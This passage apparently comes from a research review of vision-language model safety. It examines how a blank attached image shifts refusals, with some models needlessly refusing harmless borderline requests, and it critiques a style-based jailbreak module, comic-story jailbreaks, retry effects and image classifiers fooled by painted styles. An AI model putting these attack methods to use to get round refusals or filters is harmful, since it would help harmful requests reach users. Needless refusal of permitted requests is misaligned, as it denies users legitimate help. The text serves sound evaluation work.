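The borderline requests in this test covered only deception and harassment, because Zhang and colleagues took them from the top of a file sorted by category. They repeated the test on the three affected models with 300 requests from all ten of OR-Bench's categories, including privacy, self-harm and violence. Refusals rose by 52 points for Claude and 36 for GPT-4o mini, about as much as in the first test, and by 35 for Flash-Lite, compared with 23 before. The topics with the largest increases differed between models.

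### Counting the answers that changed

Because each request appears in both conditions, the study can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the requests whose outcome changed. Let b be the number that the model refused only in the second condition, c the number it refused only in the first, and n = b + c. If the condition made no difference, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed is then

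p = 2 · Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the sum runs from k = 0 to the smaller of b and c.

In one of the study's control experiments, Zhang and colleagues added a message mentioning an image, without attaching one, to 100 borderline requests for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. Refusals rose from 51 to 59, as the model newly refused 12 requests and newly answered 4. A two-sided exact binomial test on these 16 changes gives p of about 0.077, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the rise could be chance.

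They then kept the message and attached the canvas. Refusals rose from 59 to 79, with 20 requests newly refused and none newly answered (p = 2 / 2²⁰, about two in a million). Attaching an image therefore affects refusals on this model even when the text already mentions one.

Pairing does not remove all random variation, because these models can give different answers to the same request even at the setting meant to make them most consistent. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected both sides of each comparison in the same run.

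### Canvas colour and size

A blank canvas depicts nothing, so changing its colour is about as close to a pure style change as an experiment can get. The table shows how many points each image added to refusals of borderline requests, compared with no image. Sizes are in pixels.

| Attached image | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, 512 × 512 | +31 | +23 | −5 |
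| Grey, 512 × 512 | +33 | +36 | 0 |
| Black, 512 × 512 | +27 | +45 | +1 |
| White, 256 × 256 | +32 | +32 | 0 |
| White, 1536 × 1536 | +33 | +24 | −3 |
| Caption on white | +30 | +57 | +8 |
| Same caption, compressed | +25 | +56 | +1 |

Flash-Lite refused 22 requests with the black canvas that it answered with the white one, and none the other way round. For GPT-4o mini, colour and size made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues did not test colours on Claude, so the evidence that canvas colour has a large effect comes from one model.

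Qwen3-VL-8B showed the reverse pattern. At any given size, its refusal rates for white, grey and black canvases were within 7 points of one another, but for all three colours it refused more as the canvas grew. In a direct comparison, the largest white canvas produced 16 points more refusals than the smallest.

Adding content irrelevant to the request had a larger effect on some models. Compared with a blank canvas of the same size, a caption describing a mountain landscape raised refusals by 30 points on Flash-Lite and 28 on Claude. Three line drawings and three captions gave similar increases on both models, so the effect did not depend on a single image. On GPT-4o mini, the drawings lowered refusals by about 8 points compared with a blank canvas.

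Zhang and colleagues did not test natural photographs or complex scenes. Their results show that a model's refusals can depend on colour, but they do not show how much refusals would change if a photograph were restyled as a painting.

### Models with no effect or the opposite one

Zhang and colleagues also ran seven open models themselves, without added moderation, and the results varied widely. On borderline requests, the canvas raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate from 51% to 83%, and two repeats gave increases of 28 and 29 points. The rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pixtral 12B barely changed. InternVL3-8B's rate rose from 48% to 55%, which could be chance.

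The canvas made some models less safe. Pixtral's attack success rate on harmful requests rose from 48% to 81%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's rose from 37% to 76%. All 39 requests whose outcome changed for LLaVA went from a harmless response to a harmful one.

If researchers measure an image jailbreak by comparing the attack image with no image, part of the measured effect may come from attaching a file. On Pixtral, that part could be as large as 33 points. A blank or unaltered image is a better baseline.

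Older evidence also suggested that images weaken safety. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activations of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They trained a simple classifier to tell safe from harmful requests using activations from text alone, then applied it to requests with images. It labelled about 70% of the harmful requests with images as safe. The further an image moved the activations towards the safe side, the more likely the model was to answer.

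In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check by testing ten open models on 472 plainly harmful requests. Adding a blank image raised the refusal rate from 85.6% to 95.6% on Qwen3-VL-2B, but lowered it from 79.2% to 71.8% on GLM-4.1V and from 90.7% to 85.2% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GLM-4.1V and Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused about as often with an unrelated ordinary photograph as with no image. Refusal rates changed little for most of the other models, and refusal depended mainly on the text.

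These shifts are smaller than the largest ones on borderline requests, perhaps because a plainly harmful request is less ambiguous. The direction also seems to depend on the model. Even within one family, Zhang and colleagues measured increases in borderline refusals of 8 points for Qwen2-VL, 1 for Qwen2.5-VL and 28 for Qwen3-VL. The developers changed the vision encoder, training data and safety training between these versions, so the cause can't be determined from this comparison.

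### Length, servers and instructions

An image lengthens a model's input, and a model might refuse more often as its input grows. To test this, Zhang and colleagues added neutral filler to the text of borderline requests for Qwen3-VL-8B, matching the number of tokens (the units in which a model processes input) that canvases of different sizes add.

| Tokens added | Refusals with filler text | Refusals with a canvas |
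|---|---|---|
| about 64 | 47% | 73% |
| about 260 | 50% | 76% |
| about 2,310 | 54% | 86% |

The model refused 54% of the requests with nothing added, so filler never raised refusals above the starting point.

The companies' servers, rather than the models, might cause the refusals, for example through a hidden filter on requests with images. Zhang and colleagues ran Gemma 3 12B both on their own machines and through Amazon's commercial service, and the canvas raised refusals by 7 points in both cases. Because this effect is small, the comparison is weak evidence about what companies' systems might add to a larger one. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B are stronger evidence that a model can behave this way without an outside filter.

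Refusals fell only a little when a system message told the models that the image was a placeholder with no information about the request and that they should ignore it. Claude's refusal rate fell from 64% to 52%, GPT-4o mini's from 43% to 36% and Flash-Lite's from 34% to 28%. All three remained far above the 10% to 13% without an image.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the canvas had not affected, the same instruction raised refusals from 14% to 47%. In a further test with no image attached, the model refused 14% of requests with no system message, 24% when told to respond to the text of the request, and 40% when also told to disregard any attached file. Using the word "image" instead of "file" made no difference. Adding such an instruction as a safeguard could therefore cause the problem it was meant to prevent.

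The judge could also have misclassified responses, especially if models write differently when an image is present. The main results held with two other judging models, one of them from Google. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini's judgments with human labels from a related experiment and found that it overcounted refusals by about 4 points for text requests and 8 for requests with images. The difference is small, but its margin of error is wide enough that judging bias could explain a good part of the smallest increase, 23 points on Flash-Lite.

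### Could an attachment be real evidence of risk?

People may attach images more often when they ask about sensitive matters. If so, it could be sensible for a model to become more cautious whenever it receives an image. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, because they have no data on how often harmful requests come with images.

They reply that such a model should react to whether an image is attached, not to details that carry no information about risk. Its response should not depend on whether the canvas is black or white, or large or small. It should also become less cautious when a system message identifies the image as a placeholder.

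This argument is good against Flash-Lite and Qwen3-VL-8B, whose refusals varied with colour or size. It is weaker against GPT-4o mini, which reacted almost equally to every canvas, much as a model with a fixed rule about attachments would. The main evidence that GPT-4o mini wasn't following a sensible rule is that most of the extra refusals remained after the explanation. Even a sensible rule would disadvantage someone who asks a harmless question about privacy and happens to attach a picture.

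### What the extra caution prevents

The canvas also lowered attack success on harmful requests from OR-Bench for some models, from 18% to 0% for Claude, from 11% to 5% for Flash-Lite and from 6% to 1% for GPT-4o mini, though the last change could be chance. Flash stayed almost the same, at 14% and 13%. An image property unrelated to content can therefore make a model either more or less cautious, whereas attackers who restyle images are trying only to make it less cautious.

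Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. If a share π of requests is harmful, the canvas breaks even when a harmful answer is k times as bad as a needless refusal, where

k = ((1 − π) / π) · (extra refusals of harmless requests / harmful answers prevented).

If 100 of 1,000 sensitive requests were harmful, then with Claude's figures the canvas would cause 51% × 900 = 459 needless refusals and prevent 18% × 100 = 18 harmful answers. For the canvas to be worth using, a harmful answer would have to be about 26 times as bad as a needless refusal, or about 280 times as bad if only 1% of the requests were harmful. The harmful share should be measured among sensitive requests, because the canvas barely affects most neutral ones. That share is probably higher than the share among all requests.

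The benefit may also be small for models that are already hard to misuse. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to only 2% of the harmful OR-Bench requests, but adding the canvas still raised its refusals of harmless borderline requests by about 29 points.

To test the canvas where more attacks would succeed without it, Zhang and colleagues gave the same model 100 harmful requests from another collection, in their original form and in three known disguises. The canvas lowered attack success from 17% to 7% on the undisguised requests. In all ten cases that changed, the model without the canvas had begun with a refusal and then answered anyway, while with the canvas it kept refusing. For two of the disguises, attack success fell from 52% to 40% and from 51% to 46%. For the third, it rose from 63% to 73%, an increase just short of statistical significance.

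### Red circles and white circles

Colour can matter more when it has a conventional meaning. In *SAVeS*, Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026) tested VLMs on instructions for household robots that are safe in one scene and dangerous in another. For example, turning on a microwave is dangerous if there is a knife inside. They drew coloured circles around relevant objects and counted a response as a refusal if the model declined or warned of a danger.

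In 67 unsafe scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 73.1% of the time with red circles and 41.8% with white ones. In the matching safe scenes, it refused 38.8% of the time with red and 14.9% with white. Red circles therefore increased both correct refusals and false alarms. In the unsafe scenes with red circles, the model identified the actual hazard only 28.4% of the time, so it made many of its correct refusals without identifying the hazard.

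Much of this difference seems to have come from combining red circles with the word "red" in the prompt. The results for red came from a prompt that told the model to focus on red circles. When the prompt mentioned circles without naming a colour, refusals with red circles fell to 46.3% in unsafe scenes and 17.9% in safe ones, close to the results for white.

The colour affected other models less. In unsafe scenes, the gap in refusal rates between red and white was about 10 points for Qwen3-VL-32B and 7 for DeepSeek-VL, while LLaVA 13B refused almost everything with either colour. On a second set of 60 more realistic scenes, the gap for Qwen3-VL-8B shrank to 5 points, and DeepSeek-VL refused more often with white than with red.

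The same Qwen3-VL-8B model showed little sensitivity to the colour of a blank canvas. The difference may be because a red circle resembles a warning sign, while a black square has no settled meaning. There is also some evidence that the vision encoder links colour with safety. Ide and colleagues found that changing a picture's hue shifted CLIP's embedding slightly along a scale of safety, and more clearly along scales of emotion.

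### Gloomy and cheerful photographs

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the emotional tone of whole photographs. Their test pairs 584 real photographs with requests for advice that could be dangerous for a particular person. In one case, a 78-year-old woman with shaky hands asks about a buzzing electrical outlet. The models receive the photograph and the request but not the user's profile. GPT-5, which does receive the profile, rates each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including awareness of risk, empathy and fit to the user.

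The average of these ratings was higher for photographs with a negative tone, whether the request was positive, neutral or negative. On all eight VLMs tested, the tone of the photograph affected the score more than the tone of the request did. Sun and colleagues conclude that a cheerful picture can weaken a model's reaction to worrying words.

These scores measure the quality of the models' advice rather than how often they refused. The models answered directly 86% to 99% of the time, and a bare refusal would score low on helping the user to safety.

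Sun and colleagues also traced how the image affects the response in two Gemma 3 models, using 2,000 pairs of inputs with the same request but different photographs. The image changed the models' representation of the request in the early layers. By the time the models began to answer, most of the image's influence came through this changed representation rather than directly from the image. A safeguard that corrects only the last layers may therefore act too late.

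Neither experiment separates tone created by style from tone created by content. GPT-5 labelled each photograph as positive, neutral or negative, and its labels agreed closely with people's, but gloomy and cheerful photographs also show different things. A photograph of storm damage, for example, justifies more careful advice than one of a sunny campsite. To test style alone, researchers would need to make the same photograph look darker or warmer and check whether the advice changes.

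## Adding a style module to existing jailbreaks

Zhang and colleagues found that a blank canvas can change how often a model refuses, so an attacker might look for image properties that lower refusals and add them to attacks that already work. *Adversarial Style Optimization* (CVPR 2026) trains an image editor to restyle the pictures in existing jailbreaks and presents the editor as an add-on module for many base attacks. It argues that VLMs have a comprehension–safety gap, in which they understand a picture whatever its style but refuse less often when it has certain styles.

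### Twenty comparisons

The paper tests the module with four base attacks. QR Attack and IDEATOR pair a request with a picture of related content, HIMRD splits a harmful request between the text and the picture, and SI Attack shuffles words and image patches. The requests come from the MM-SafetyBench and VLBreakBench collections. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, without and with the module.

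| Collection and base attack | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, QR Attack | 39.0 → 43.0 | 37.8 → 44.4 | 54.3 → 57.4 | 55.0 → 62.8 |
| MM-SafetyBench, SI Attack | 39.3 → 42.6 | 37.8 → 44.3 | 53.5 → 57.4 | 55.8 → 62.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, HIMRD | 87.4 → 89.5 | 52.9 → 55.4 | 72.8 → 71.8 | 76.0 → 76.7 |
| VLBreakBench, IDEATOR | 48.3 → 53.3 | 47.1 → 52.3 | 74.8 → 75.5 | 66.2 → 66.9 |
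| VLBreakBench, SI Attack | 49.7 → 53.2 | 48.4 → 51.3 | 75.5 → 77.7 | 59.0 → 65.5 |

Adding the style module changed attack success rates by −1.0 to +7.8 points, with a median of about +3.4 and only one decrease. The choice of base attack can matter far more. On Qwen3-VL, adding the module to QR Attack raised its success rate by 4 points, while HIMRD without the module scored 48 points higher than QR Attack.

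Many of the extra successes were on requests that are arguably not very harmful. The paper breaks down its MM-SafetyBench results by category, and the totals match those for Qwen3-VL. The module added a net 67 successes to QR Attack's 655, out of 1,680 requests, as calculated from the percentages and category sizes. Legal opinions, political lobbying, financial advice and government decisions accounted for 36 of the 67. Illegal activity, hate speech, malware and physical harm together accounted for only 6, and the success rate for illegal activity stayed at 2.1%.

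QR Attack already succeeded on 84% of the lobbying requests and 88% of the financial ones without the module. Rates this high can mean that the requests were not very harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from another collection and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

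### How few items the commercial results rest on

*Adversarial Style Optimization* does not state how many items it used to test the commercial models, but its percentages imply about 129 from MM-SafetyBench and 139 from VLBreakBench. For example, 54.26% is 70 out of 129, and 74.82% is 104 out of 139. The percentages for the open models fit much larger sets, of about 1,680 and 901 items.

With 129 items and a success rate near 55%, the standard error of a single rate is

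√(0.55 × 0.45 / 129) ≈ 0.044,

or about 4 points. Three of the gains on commercial models, each between 0.7 and 0.8 points, come from a single extra item. The one negative result may partly reflect missing data, since its two percentages fit 91 successes out of 125 and 89 out of 124.

McNemar's test is a better way to check whether a difference is real than a standard error for each rate, because both versions of an attack use largely the same items. The test depends on how many items changed outcome, which the paper does not report. In the best case for the module, it gained g items and lost none, and the p-value is 2/2ᵍ, which is 0.06 for five items and 0.03 for six. A gain of fewer than six items therefore cannot reach the usual cut-off of 0.05.

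Only three of the ten commercial comparisons show a gain that large (8, 9 and 10 items), all on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even the 10-item gain could be due to chance. For example, if the module gained 20 items and lost 10, p would be about 0.10.

Results rose in nine of the ten comparisons on commercial models and in all ten on open models. Such consistency is hard to attribute to chance, even though many of the comparisons share items. But selecting the best style and allowing extra attempts would also raise nearly every result.

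### The best of sixteen styles

Before any training, the method tries 16 ready-made styles and selects the one with the highest success rate for the model and set of requests. On the two open models, this untuned style raised the success rate of the base attacks by 1.3 to 2.3 points.

The paper attributes the vast majority of the full gain to the training that follows, but training accounted for only 60% to 67% of the gain for QR Attack and SI Attack. For HIMRD, it accounted for 16% on Qwen3-VL and 48% on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, so the untuned style contributed more.

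The gain from the untuned style could come from selecting the best of 16 styles. If none of the styles had any effect, their success rates would still differ by chance, and the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best style would look about 1.8 points better than average. Testing the chosen style on new requests would remove this bias, but the method appears to choose and test the style on the same requests.

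An experiment with random noise gives a rough estimate of the chance variation. The supplement to *Adversarial Style Optimization* reports results for QR Attack images with five strengths of unstructured noise. On Qwen3-VL, the success rates ranged from 38.8% to 40.5%, compared with 39.0% without noise. They averaged 39.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, though five results are few for estimating a spread. With that average and spread, the best of 16 runs would reach about 41.0% on average. The best untuned style reached 40.48%, the same as the best noise level.

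There is also some evidence that the differences between styles are real. One family of styles tended to outperform the others with two base attacks on both models examined, Qwen3-VL and GPT-4.1-mini, which would be unlikely to happen by chance alone. Some styles may well help an attack slightly, but the untuned results do not give a reliable estimate of how much.

On GPT-4.1-mini, noise seemed to weaken the attack. The success rate was 48.0% to 50.8% with noise, 54.3% for the base attack alone and 57.4% with the style module. The paper concludes that the module works through style rather than by degrading the picture. However, none of the five noise percentages can come from a whole number of successes out of 129 items, and one of them, 50.09%, requires more than 500. So the noise runs seem to have used a different set of items from the base attack, which could explain some or all of the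 apparent drop.

### One try or ten

The module also makes repeated attempts. If a restyled picture fails, the method returns to that item later and generates another, making up to ten attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent chance p of success. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 40% of the time. The same attack will therefore look much stronger with ten attempts than with one.

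The paper does not report giving the base attacks the same number of attempts as the module. If each base image had only one, the comparison combines the effect of style with the effect of retrying. A small chance of success per attempt would be enough to explain the gains. IDEATOR failed on 51.7% of items on Qwen3-VL, and the module recovered about a tenth of those failures. Ten attempts with a 1% chance of success each would recover 9.6% of them. For the largest gain in the table, QR Attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chance of about 2% per attempt would be enough.

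The supplement includes a test of how the number of attempts affects IDEATOR's success rate with the module.

| Further attempts allowed | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.28% | 47.06% |
| Up to 5 | 52.72% | 49.94% |
| Up to 10 | 53.27% | 52.28% |
| Up to 15 | 53.72% | 52.83% |

With no further attempts, both rates match those of the base attack to two decimal places. The first row seems more likely to show the base attack without restyling than a first restyled attempt that added nothing, because even an ineffective style would probably change a few outcomes. If so, the table has no result for a single restyled attempt, which is needed for a fair comparison with the base attack.

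Unequal numbers of attempts have distorted other comparisons too. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that compared one attack's best result from 392 responses with another attack's single response. An attack with only a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. They also sampled 50 responses to each of 160 requests, without any jailbreak, from an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, which used a somewhat different judge, reported an 88% success rate on the same model for the best of 17 jailbreak methods.

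Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that success rates keep rising with the number of randomly varied attempts, but that an input that has worked once works again only about 20% of the time. Biroli (2026) disputes the exact mathematical form of that rise in *Escaping Alignment*, but does not dispute that more attempts bring more successes.

Because the repeat rate is low, one simple check would be to resubmit each successful restyled picture and count only the new responses. Another would be to give the base attack ten attempts with small, arbitrary changes to the picture, such as slight crops. If that produced the same gain, the gain would not be specific to style.

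The supplement reports five runs of the method with different random seeds, using QR Attack and IDEATOR on the two open models. In all four combinations, the average success rate was higher with the module, and the one-standard-deviation error bars did not overlap, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the difference on these models. But if every run gave the module its extra attempts and the base attack only one, all five would share the same bias. There are no repeated runs for the commercial models, where the small number of items makes them more necessary.

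### Errors by the automatic judge

*Adversarial Style Optimization* relies on an automatic judge, HarmBench, to decide which responses are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors affect the measured success rate. If α is the true rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly calls harmful. Using the same judge for two attacks does not make the comparison fair if the judge makes more errors on one of them.

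*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) measured such errors by comparing the majority vote of three automatic judges, including HarmBench, with human labels on 2,869 responses. For harmful requests, the majority vote wrongly flagged 10.0% of harmless responses and missed 18.3% of harmful ones.

Suppose an attack's true success rate is 40% and restyling leaves it unchanged but raises the judge's false-positive rate from 10% to 15%. The measured success rate would rise by 3 points, nearly the module's median gain. This could happen if a model only partly recognises what a restyled picture shows and invents part of its response. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that such responses can lead judges to wrongly report success.

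Repeated attempts also make false successes more likely. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, ten harmless responses to the same request have an 18% chance of including at least one false success. The same type of judge also helped train the module, so the module could have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Human labels on a sample of the final responses would show whether it had.

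### Does the model still understand the picture?

The conference abstract of *Adversarial Style Optimization* claims that VLMs "can robustly understand content regardless of visual style". The main experiments measure only harmful responses, and neither the paper nor its supplement reports a comprehension test on the restyled pictures. To show a comprehension–safety gap, a study would need to ask the target model to describe each picture or read its text, before and after restyling. It could then compare refusals on the pictures the model understood in both versions.

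The paper also reports no human check that the altered pictures kept their content. The supplement describes them as recognisable to humans but gives no measurements. The training objective rewards success against the target and has no term for preserving content, unlike the relighting attack, which at least penalised large visual changes. An editor trained this way could remove a detail, distort a word or add something new if that made the attack more successful.

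Distorted words are a particular concern because models seem to react more to dangerous text than to dangerous scenes. When Li and colleagues paired images with a neutral question, models refused 10% to 93% of natural harmful images, depending on the model, but 61% to 100% of images containing harmful text. If restyling made such text harder to read, refusals could fall because the model had failed to recognise the harmful words. The remedy would then be to improve how well models read stylised text, rather than to add more refusal training.

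Other studies give mixed support to the claim that VLMs understand pictures in any style. *GSM8K-V* (2025) turns school maths problems into picture stories and tests models on versions that look like Pixar films, Ghibli films or real life. Depending on the style, GPT-4o solved 27.3% to 29.7% of them and Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved 17.4% to 18.2%. The differences between styles were small, but all three styles are clear and detailed, and the models got most of the problems wrong in every one.

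More extreme styles greatly reduce accuracy. *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2025) tested open VLMs by showing them a picture of a face or a word and asking which of four other pictures showed the same face or word. Some of the answer pictures had ordinary changes such as blur or noise. A diffusion model had redrawn others, keeping the layout but strongly changing the appearance. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 25.

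| Who answered | Faces, unaltered | Faces, ordinary changes | Faces, restyled | Words, unaltered | Words, ordinary changes | Words, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 78.2 | 80.5 | 10.0 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 19.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.2 | 84.4 | 43.2 | 96.0 | 93.2 | 32.1 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 89.1 | 100 | 100 | 83.9 |

Only two people judged the pictures, each looking at a sample, but their results suggest that most of the restyled content was still recognisable, while the models often failed to recognise it. These pictures were meant to be difficult, and those from the jailbreak module may be much easier to understand. Still, the results contradict any general claim that VLMs understand content regardless of style.

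*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) provides better evidence that presentation can affect refusals while the content stays readable. The researchers asked 18 VLMs only to describe pictures of written instructions. They then changed the background, rotated the text or made it smaller, and used text-recognition software to help check that it was still legible. Most changes raised refusal rates by 5 to 12 percentage points. On a noisy background, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pictures of harmful instructions rose from 70% to 82%.

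Refusal in these models therefore depends on form, as *Adversarial Style Optimization* argues, but an arbitrary change of form seems more likely to increase refusals than to reduce them. Sensitivity also varied between models. GPT-4.1-mini's refusal rate moved by more than 25 points across the changes Ren and colleagues tested, which included translating the text, while the Gemini models moved by less than 5 points on average. The style module, however, had its largest gains on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a model whose refusal rate is stable under Ren and colleagues' changes may not be stable under the style module.

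The effect of a style change can also depend on where it is applied. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gives models conflicting evidence in text and in an image, and measures which source they follow. Recolouring all the text in the image or its whole background had little effect, but recolouring only the part that contained the answer had a much larger one, presumably because it drew attention to the answer. A trained editor could also make some parts of a picture more prominent than others, and the effect of this would be hard to separate from that of the overall style.

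### Filters, other targets and newer models

The experiments measure whether a model gives a harmful response. *Adversarial Style Optimization* reports no tests with external safety filters, which could stop that response from reaching a user. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, added filters to several language models and tested them against ten text jailbreaks. At least one filter could detect nearly every type of attack. For example, one attack on the open model Mistral-7B succeeded for 94% of requests without a filter, but only 9% of the harmful cases got past Llama Guard's checks of both the prompt and the response.

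A company may not be running the filter that works best against a given attack, and filters also block some harmless requests. These results also concern text, so they do not show how well a filter would recognise a harmful request in a restyled picture. An output filter that reads only the response is less exposed to this problem, because restyling the picture does not disguise the words of a harmful answer.

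It is also unknown whether the module transfers to other models. The method selects a style and trains the editor for a particular target, and the paper reports no tests of the finished pictures on any other model. The most effective individual style differed between Qwen3-VL and GPT-4.1-mini, which suggests that transfer could be limited. Without transfer, an attacker would have to send the target many harmful requests. Trying 16 styles on 129 items takes 2,064 requests before any training, which would give a company that monitors its users many chances to notice.

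All four target models are from 2025, and newer models may react differently. Even models of similar age can differ widely in their response to the same attack. In Tan and colleagues' tests of comic-strip jailbreaks, the combined success rate was 90.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but 31.5% for GPT-5.

### Comics and stories

Tan and colleagues made 1,167 three-panel comics, each with a harmful or harmless goal in the last panel, and asked 20 VLMs to continue the story. The comics were far more successful as jailbreaks than plain requests or the same words placed on unrelated pictures. This might seem to show that an unusual style weakens safety.

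Part of this difference again comes from the number of attempts, because the combined success rate counts a harmful goal as achieved if any of up to five comic versions works. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 14.5% for plain text, 75.0% for the best single comic version and 90.0% for all versions combined. For GPT-5, the figures were 4.5%, 19.0% and 31.5%. Extra attempts cannot explain the whole effect, since even the best single version succeeded much more often than plain text.

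Besides looking different from plain requests, the comics contain a story, a role for the model to play and something unfinished for it to complete. To see how much the pictures mattered, Tan and colleagues wrote the same stories as text and tested them on three open models. The table shows the combined success rate in per cent.

| Model | No story | Story in text | Story as a comic |
|---|---|---|---|
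| Gemma 3 12B | 43.0 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 39.0 | 65.5 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 |

The text story's effect was larger than the whole effect on Gemma, nearly as large on Qwen and somewhat over half as large on Llama. Tan and colleagues conclude that they cannot attribute the weaker safety to the visual form alone. They leave it to later work to separate the effects of the picture, the role-play and the request to complete a story.

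The same problem could affect a style module whenever a new style makes the picture look like part of a story. Researchers could measure the effect of style separately by drawing the same panels in several styles while keeping the story, wording and task fixed. Tan and colleagues used a consistent style for each type of comic, so their results do not include that comparison.

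## Image safety classifiers faced with paintings and generated pictures

A restyled picture that gets past a VLM's refusal training may still have to pass a safety classifier. The most direct evidence on how classifiers handle artistic pictures is about two years old and comes from *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 pictures, half from the web and half AI-generated. All eight judge the picture itself, unlike detectors that read a model's internal states. Newer systems have overtaken them, but the study includes a rare attempt to change only the style of an unsafe picture.

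Qu and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of pictures made mostly with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They labelled the results by hand, using the 11 unsafe categories in OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. Of the 10,146 pictures they kept, they labelled 4,048 as unsafe.

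### Two kinds of classifier

Five of the classifiers are conventional. An image network turns the picture into an embedding, and a small final component turns the embedding into a verdict. Four of the five use CLIP as the image network:

- Q16 compares the picture's embedding with two learned embeddings, one for morally positive pictures and one for morally negative ones, and picks the closer.
- NSFW_Detector adds a small network that scores sexual content.
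- Stable Diffusion's built-in filter blocks a picture whose embedding is too close to any of 20 sensitive concepts.
- MultiHeaded has separate outputs for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political pictures.

NudeNet, the fifth, does not use CLIP. Its developers trained it to recognise nudity from about 160,000 automatically labelled pictures.

The other three classifiers are general VLMs: LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V. Qu and colleagues asked each VLM in three wordings whether a picture was safe, and took the majority answer. A small language model sorted the free-text answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain. The researchers counted a refusal as "unsafe", because the picture had presumably triggered the VLM's own safeguards. VLMs are slower and more expensive than conventional classifiers (GPT-4V took 50 minutes and cost $20 for 1,000 pictures), but they can follow a written policy.

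### Scores on real and generated pictures

Qu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision (P) is the share of flagged pictures that are really unsafe, and recall (R) is the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The table gives F1 for the two categories that Qu and colleagues studied most closely, with a dash where a classifier does not cover the category. For reference, a classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of about 0.64.

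| Classifier | Sexual, real | Sexual, generated | Violent, real | Violent, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.247 | 0.533 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.413 | 0.632 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.606 | 0.629 |
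| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.712 |

The conventional classifiers did worse on generated pictures, except for MultiHeaded, which was trained on 800 generated pictures. This fits the idea that a classifier does best on the kind of picture it learned from. But LLaVA, which was not trained as a safety classifier, also did much better on generated pictures.

F1 also depends on the share of pictures that are unsafe, which makes scores on real and generated pictures hard to compare. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the unsafe share. That share was 36% for real pictures and 44% for generated ones, so flagging everything would give F1 scores of 0.53 and 0.61. InstructBLIP's overall scores were slightly lower, at 0.520 and 0.589. GPT-4V scored 0.712 and 0.707.

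The real and generated pictures also differ in subject. GPT-4V scored 0.556 on real hateful pictures and 0.254 on generated ones, but its score for political pictures rose from 0.605 to 0.909. Such large changes in opposite directions probably have more to do with what the pictures show than with how they look.

### Photographs turned into paintings

To understand the errors, Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified pictures by similarity. Many of the generated ones showed nudity or fighting in an artistic style, and many were grids of several small pictures.

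They then tested both features directly on 40 realistic unsafe pictures from the web, 20 sexual and 20 violent, that the relevant classifiers had flagged correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to redraw each picture as a painting at six strengths, arranged each picture in grids of three sizes, and checked by hand whether the content had survived. Only 17 of the 40 pictures kept their content in every version, so using an image editor to change only the style often changes the content too.

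NSFW_Detector, NudeNet and Q16 generally flagged fewer of the remaining pictures as the painted style grew stronger. Larger grids had a similar effect.

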